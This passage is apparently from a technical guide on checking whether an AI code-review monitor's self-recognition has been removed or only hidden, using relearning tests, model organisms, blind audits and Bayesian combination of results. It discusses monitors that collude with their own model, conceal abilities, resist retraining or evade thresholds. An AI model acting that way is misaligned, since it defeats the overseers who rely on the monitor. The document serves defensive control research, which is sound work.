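The developer must choose the target accuracy in advance, because the number of training examples saved depends on it. Results from small training sets also vary with the examples drawn, so each point on the curve should average the results of several copies trained on different random samples. With 500 independent test texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, even before this variation is included. The developer should also try the same set of learning rates on both copies and select the best rate for each using texts that aren't in the final test.

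A famous competitor may be a poor choice of foreign author because the monitor could already know its style well. The monitor would then need few examples to start claiming that style, and the savings would be small even if its self-recognition were only hidden. A less familiar model is better, provided that its work is of similar quality.

### Why the monitor's own text may be easier to learn

Savings of 90% do not prove that the ability was hidden. The monitor predicts the worker's text with unusual confidence, and it may still do so after a treatment has removed every link between that confidence and its judgements of authorship. The copy retrained to recognise the worker's text then needs to learn only that easily predicted text is "mine". The copy trained to recognise a foreign author has no such cue and must learn that author's style.

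To estimate this advantage, the developer can run the same two training tasks on a reference model that never had self-recognition. It learns to claim its own text in one task and the foreign author's in the other. Suppose it needs 200 examples for its own text and 400 for the foreign author's, which is a saving of 50%. Then

unexplained advantage = (400 / 40) / (400 / 200) = 5

The treated monitor relearned to recognize its own text five times as fast as its natural advantage would predict, so it has probably kept something beyond that advantage. If it had needed 200 examples, it would have relearned at the predicted speed (a ratio of 1), and its savings of 50% would not be evidence of concealment.

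Without a list of the training data behind self-recognition, the developer has to use substitutes for an exact reference model, and these are likely to bias the test in opposite directions. The monitor's base version probably lacks both the recognition and the extra confidence on its own text, so it may have a smaller natural advantage than the monitor. Using it could make real removal look like concealment. Another company's chat model that scores at chance on recognition tests probably does have the extra confidence. It may also have a latent ability that those tests missed, in which case it would relearn too quickly and make concealment look normal. If the treated monitor's savings are well above those of both models, concealment is a fairly safe conclusion. If they fall between the two, the test is inconclusive.

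In a variant that removes part of the problem, the developer trains both copies on the same texts by the worker and one foreign author, and swaps only the labels. Both copies then have to learn the same distinction, so neither can benefit from a more recognizable style. Any remaining head start must come from the monitor's readiness to connect the worker's text with the word "mine", though differences in quality could contribute to it, since models tend to claim the text they prefer.

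The developer can also check whether leniency returns along with recognition. None of the training examples includes a verdict on flawed code, so they do not teach leniency directly. Suppose the refund monitor's authorship gap was 1 point after treatment and rises to 15 points in the copy that has relearned to claim the worker's text. St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition training can make a model favour the text it learns to claim, so the other copy, trained to claim the foreign author's text, is again the control. If that copy's leniency towards the foreign author rises by only 3 points, most of the returning gap probably reflects a link the treatment left in place between self-recognition and verdicts.

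### What fast and slow return mean

| Worker's text | Foreign author's text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | The ability was hidden, if the savings exceed those of the reference models |
| Fast | Fast | The monitor learns any author's style quickly |
| Slow | As fast as in the untreated copy | Removal, or an obstacle specific to the worker's text |
| Slow | Slower than in the untreated copy | The treatment damaged the monitor or made it harder to train |

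If the ability returns quickly for both authors, the result does not suggest concealment, but the relearning claim still fails, because training on 40 examples takes little effort whether the monitor is remembering or learning afresh. The developer would then need to keep authorship labels out of future training and repeat the recognition tests after every update. A fast return for both authors may be the usual outcome for frontier models, because they already recognise other labs' styles well.

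A fast return also reveals nothing about motive, since a trained denial and a deliberate one would show the same savings.

Slow return is harder to interpret because it can have many causes. The developer may have used the wrong format or too low a learning rate. Some treatments are designed to make later training difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and found that after they tried many settings, retraining worked about as well as it did on the original model. Poor transfer between formats is another possible cause. In one of St. Amand and colleagues' models, recognition training on one format barely carried over to others. The developer should therefore first run the test on a copy of the untreated monitor that has only been told to deny authorship. If retraining can't quickly restore recognition in that copy, its failure to do so in the treated monitor isn't evidence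 of removal.

The shape of the retraining curve can help distinguish removal from concealment. If the copy learning to claim the worker's text stays at or below chance for the first 100 examples and then jumps to 80%, it may have kept the ability and spent those examples overcoming a trained habit of rejecting that text. A gradual rise similar to the reference models' curves fits removal better.

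A scheming monitor might also interfere with the retraining. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models can be made to resist reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and can't be rewarded for an answer it never tries. Supervised training partly solves this because the developer supplies the right answer, which the developer always knows when the question is about authorship. In that study, supervised examples quickly restored the suppressed abilities. However, the models had learned to resist reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how a model that resisted supervised training would behave. Labelled examples also bring back the problem that Feng and colleagues describe, because the more examples a monitor needs before it shows the ability, the more likely it is that they taught it the ability from scratch.

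## Checking the tests on known cases and combining their results

A monitor that still recognises its own model's work could pass any of the tests described so far. To learn how often that would happen, the developer has to run the tests on monitors whose condition someone already knows. Researchers call these model organisms, meaning models deliberately trained to have a certain property so that a test for it can be checked. Checking tests of removal requires four kinds of model organism.

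| Kind | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ability intact | The untreated monitor | Shows whether the test detects self-recognition at all |
| Ability concealed | A copy that has the ability but does not normally show it | Gives the hit rate |
| Ability removed, as far as anyone can establish | A treated copy that has passed other tests | Gives the false-alarm rate |
| Ability never present | The monitor's base version, if it scores at chance | Gives the false-alarm rate with a safer label |

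The builders have to prove that an organism meant to conceal the ability still has it. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as a sandbagger only if its password produced a repeatable, statistically significant rise of at least 10 percentage points in its score on some task. They also rejected honest models that had lost more than 5 points in training, because nobody could verify that such a model had really lost the ability.

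That difficulty also affects organisms that are supposed to have lost the ability. Without a clean reference model, the developer can only pick copies that have passed other tests, which must not include the test being checked. If the developer labels copies "removed" because they relearned slowly, the relearning test will appear to raise no false alarms.

A test's hit rate is the share of concealed organisms it exposes. Its false-alarm rate is the share of organisms without the ability that it wrongly accuses. Together they give the value of a pass:

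P(pass | removed) / P(pass | concealed) = (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate)

If a test flags 40% of the model organisms with concealed self-recognition and 5% of the others, the others are about 1.6 times as likely to pass (0.95 / 0.6). A pass should therefore change the developer's mind only slightly.

### Auditors who do not know the answer

A tester who knows that a model is hiding something may keep looking until something turns up, so the people who test the organisms should not be the ones who built them. Taylor and colleagues had two teams of three or four people, and a referee who enforced the rules and judged the auditors' arguments. The auditors could prepare their methods in advance, but their time was counted from when they received the models. They started the second phase without knowing their results from the first. To win, they needed the referee to rate the evidence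 behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Taylor and colleagues had already run a 40-hour trial game to check the handover and look for leaks between the teams.

The honest models had harmless quirks, so the auditors could not win merely by noticing that a model had been retrained. A developer can get the same protection by giving all the organisms similar amounts of retraining. The builders were not allowed to train their models against probes and other methods that read activations, so those methods remained independent tests.

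Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answers. In an earlier game mentioned in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. Its average success rate was 51.3% on models whose training method made them easiest to audit and 22.2% on those whose method made them hardest.

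These hit rates do not show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, because every model in the benchmark had one. False positives are a real risk, because one tool, which steered models towards honesty, often made them admit to faults they did not have. The agent found the right behaviour in 22.3% of runs with this tool and 35.5% without it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools. The developer should therefore record each test's raw result separately from the auditor's conclusion.

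### How closely the organisms resemble a real monitor

Training a model to have one property can damage it in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking that an organism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its other abilities, and reasons and represents text much as the original model does. The paper examined 80 published organisms that had learned to follow a hidden rule. On average, these kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot tell it from the original's.

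Damage can make a hidden property easier or harder to find. Wang and colleagues built 163 organisms with planted medical biases. Among those biased by race, the ones with better medical accuracy revealed more of the bias to the researchers' tools. Among those biased by gender, the ones with better chat quality revealed less. A developer therefore can't simply correct the hit rate for damage afterwards. One way to limit the damage is to move the weights part of the way back to the original:

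W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here *W₀* is the original model, *W₁* is the trained organism, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. In one organism, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and became too weak only at 0.6 or below. As *q* decreased, the organism's medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original model's.

The training method affects how easily a behaviour can be detected, even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small organisms with harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, using seven training methods. They used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to look for the quirks. It was right 41.1% of the time on these organisms, but 16.3% of the time on models that had learned a quirk from another organism's outputs. Shuffling the order of the training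 data made little difference in the one family of organisms where they tried it.

Testing on a hundred copies made by one method may therefore reveal little about how well the test detects concealment that arose in another way. The developer should use several methods and report the lowest hit rate as well as the average. Small samples also leave the hit rate uncertain. If a test exposes 9 of 10 models known to conceal self-recognition, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. With 90 of 100, it runs from about 82% to 95%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models were too few to estimate detection rates.

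### Trained concealment and chosen concealment

These organisms conceal things because they were trained to, whereas a scheming monitor would do so for its own reasons. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A fine-tuned model may be more like the opossum, giving a false answer whenever a certain cue appears. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no confirmed examples of strategic deception, so they cannot test whether a detector would work on it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adds that models trained to deceive stay within a range of strategies that humans have defined, which makes them broadly predictable.

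There is some evidence that a detector's accuracy depends on what led the model to lie. *Did you lie?* reports that three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had been told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, a detector that works on trained lies may not work on strategic ones.

The best reply is that most tests of a monitor check for the ability itself, regardless of why the monitor hides it. If self-recognition has survived, retraining should bring it back quickly whether the monitor was denying authorship by reflex or by choice. Concealment is also more likely to be a reflex than a choice. The refund monitor's "I cannot tell" is a reflex, and a model organism made in the same way is a direct example of the problem.

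The reply is weaker for tests that a scheming monitor could influence, for example by spotting a honeypot or resisting retraining. For these tests, the developer should assume that the measured hit rate is too high and repeat the calculation with a lower one. Naturally occurring cases would also help. *Telling FIBS (2026)* evaluates deception probes on eight models whose behaviour was trained in by researchers, and on what it calls a natural model organism, using 90 politically sensitive questions. Nobody appears to have found a natural case of concealed self-recognition.

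### Combining three results

Suppose the refund monitor has passed three tests, and calibration gave the following invented rates.

| Result | Probability if removed | Probability if concealed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the behavioural tests | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Relearns slowly | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 |
| No gap returns in the causal test | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.13 |

If removal and concealment were equally likely beforehand and the results are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

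odds of removal = 1 × 1.58 × 8.00 × 2.13 ≈ 26.9

probability of removal = 26.9 / (1 + 26.9) ≈ 96%

Most of this comes from the relearning test. The other two results alone would give a 77% probability of removal. But the 0.10 chance that a concealing model relearns slowly came from trained organisms, and a real schemer might resist retraining more often than they do. If it relearns slowly half the time, the ratio for that test falls from 8 to 1.6, the odds of removal fall to 5.4, and the probability falls to about 84%.

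Even odds of removal may also be too high a starting estimate. Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovered most of the pretrained knowledge that unlearning methods had supposedly removed. If only one treatment in ten achieves removal, passing the same three tests gives a 75% probability of removal, or 37% with the pessimistic rate for relearning.

### Tests that share a weakness

Multiplying the ratios assumes that a concealed monitor that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. But the behavioural and causal tests both count how often the monitor flags planted flaws, so a monitor that recognises planted flaws may pass both. With independent results, 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of concealed monitors would pass the pair. If every concealed monitor that passes the causal test also passes the behavioural ones, the figure is 40%. The odds of removal are then

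(0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.10) ≈ 16

which is a probability of about 94%. In the worst case, the same concealed monitors pass all three tests, and the share that does so equals the lowest of the three rates.

| Among concealed monitors | Slow relearning in 10% | Slow relearning in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All three results are independent | 96% | 84% |
| The behavioural and causal tests share a weakness | 94% | 76% |
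| All three tests share a weakness | 87% | 62% |

Each figure is the probability that self-recognition has been removed, given that the monitor passed all three tests. The figures assume even starting odds and independent test results for monitors that have lost the ability. Instead of guessing how often monitors that conceal self-recognition pass a combination of tests, the developer can count how many model organisms with concealed self-recognition pass it and use that figure directly.

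Tests can also share an assumption. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics (2026)* observes that the successful probes for deception all rely on the model lying. A biased monitor that sincerely judges code written by its own model to be safe isn't lying, so ten such probes could all miss it. A relearning test or an audit of randomly chosen real code changes would add more than another probe.

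In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that a model can pass one check and fail another, and they warn that a provider could report only the favourable results. The developer should therefore list the tests in advance and report all the results.

### A decision procedure

The developer should start with the tests of recognition and verdicts, which take the least work, then test the internal state, and leave retraining until last. If a treatment fails an early test, the developer can skip the tests that take more work.

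| Claim | Refuted if | Test further if | Supported if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The monitor identifies its model's work better than chance in any format, with quality and length balanced | It scores below chance, or control skills fall too | It scores at chance in every held-out format, including questions about which lab's model wrote a text |
| Verdicts | The authorship gap exceeds the chosen margin, and neither a shared blind spot nor unequal flaws explain it | The interval for the gap crosses the margin, or the monitor may have recognised the test | The whole interval lies within the margin, on held-out cases in the deployment format |
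| Internal signal | Restoring or erasing the signal reopens the gap, and the control edits do not | The causal test does not affect the untreated copy either | The causal test changes the untreated copy's verdicts but not the treated monitor's |
| Relearning | Recognition returns after little training or after a routine update | The head start lies between those of the two reference models | Recognition returns slowly, with no more of a head start than the reference models have |

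Any one of these refutations rules out removal, though a monitor that fails only the self-report claim may still be fair enough to use.

Since a monitor can fail any of the tests even after losing the ability, the developer should repeat a failed test with new texts and new copies of the monitor. In the worked example, a monitor that passed the other two tests but relearned quickly would still have a 43% chance of having had its self-recognition removed, because a fifth of monitors that have lost the ability also fail the relearning test. If the monitor fails again, passes on other tests cannot make up for it.

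The internal-signal claim depends on the causal test, because a probe alone can neither refute nor support it.

If nothing refutes removal, the developer still has to decide whether the combined probability is high enough. One way is to estimate the harm if the answer is wrong. Before treatment, the refund monitor missed 25 more of every 100 harmful changes when its own model had written them. If concealment would bring back that whole gap, a 16% chance of concealment means an expected 4 extra misses per 100, and a 4% chance means 1. This average could understate the danger from a colluding monitor, which might be lenient only on the most harmful changes.

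### Retesting after an update

A result applies to one set of weights, one set of review instructions and one worker. After retraining the monitor, even on unrelated material, the developer should repeat the recognition tests in several formats and the four-cell test with new cases. If the review instructions change, the developer should repeat the same checks and add new probes. If the worker changes, the developer needs new samples of the worker's output. The developer should repeat the full set of tests, including relearning, whenever it changes the treatment or moves to a new base model. A new base model also requires some new organisms, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the training methods that produced the most readable organisms in one model family did not always do so in another.

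The original result becomes less reliable with each update that isn't followed by a retest. If each update has a 5% chance of restoring self-recognition, a monitor that started with a 96% probability of removal would have about a 57% probability after ten updates without a retest.

Frequent retesting also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run after each of 12 monthly updates, has a 46% chance of wrongly failing a sound monitor at least once. The developer should decide beforehand how to confirm a failure, and should restrict what the monitor may approve alone until the confirmation result is in. Repeated passes on the same test are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a monitor that concealed its ability from that test once will probably do so again.

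### When the answer stays uncertain

The developer can replace the monitor with a different company's model. That model didn't write the worker's changes, so it has no work of its own to favor. But it may be worse at finding flaws, it may share some of the worker's blind spots, and using it may mean sending private code to another company. The four-cell test should show whether the replacement is worthwhile.

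A team can keep the original monitor's skill by running both monitors and sending a change to a human if either flags it. The treated refund monitor misses 21% of its own model's harmful changes. If the outside model misses 19%, the pair would miss about 4% if their errors were independent, but 19% if the treated monitor also missed every change that the outside model missed. The pair also raises more false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 9% of harmless changes, the pair flags about 17%, so humans would review about 1,700 of every 10,000 harmless changes instead of 900.

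The developer can keep a single monitor by having another model rewrite each change before review, but that model must then run for every review. Rewriting leaves some cues about the author and can fix a flaw by accident, so the developer should keep the original for human reviewers and plant known flaws to measure how many survive the rewriting.

Lowering the threshold for the worker's changes takes fewer resources. The refund change scored 3, so sending every change that scores 3 or more to a human would have caught it. However, this adds false alarms and works only while the monitor's leniency stays about the same, and a colluding monitor could get around the threshold by giving the change a 0.

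The developer can require human review of the most sensitive code, whatever the monitor decides. If 3% of 10,000 monthly changes affect payments, people would review 300 changes a month, including the refund change. The reviewers could miss the deleted check, and the other 9,700 changes would still depend on the monitor.
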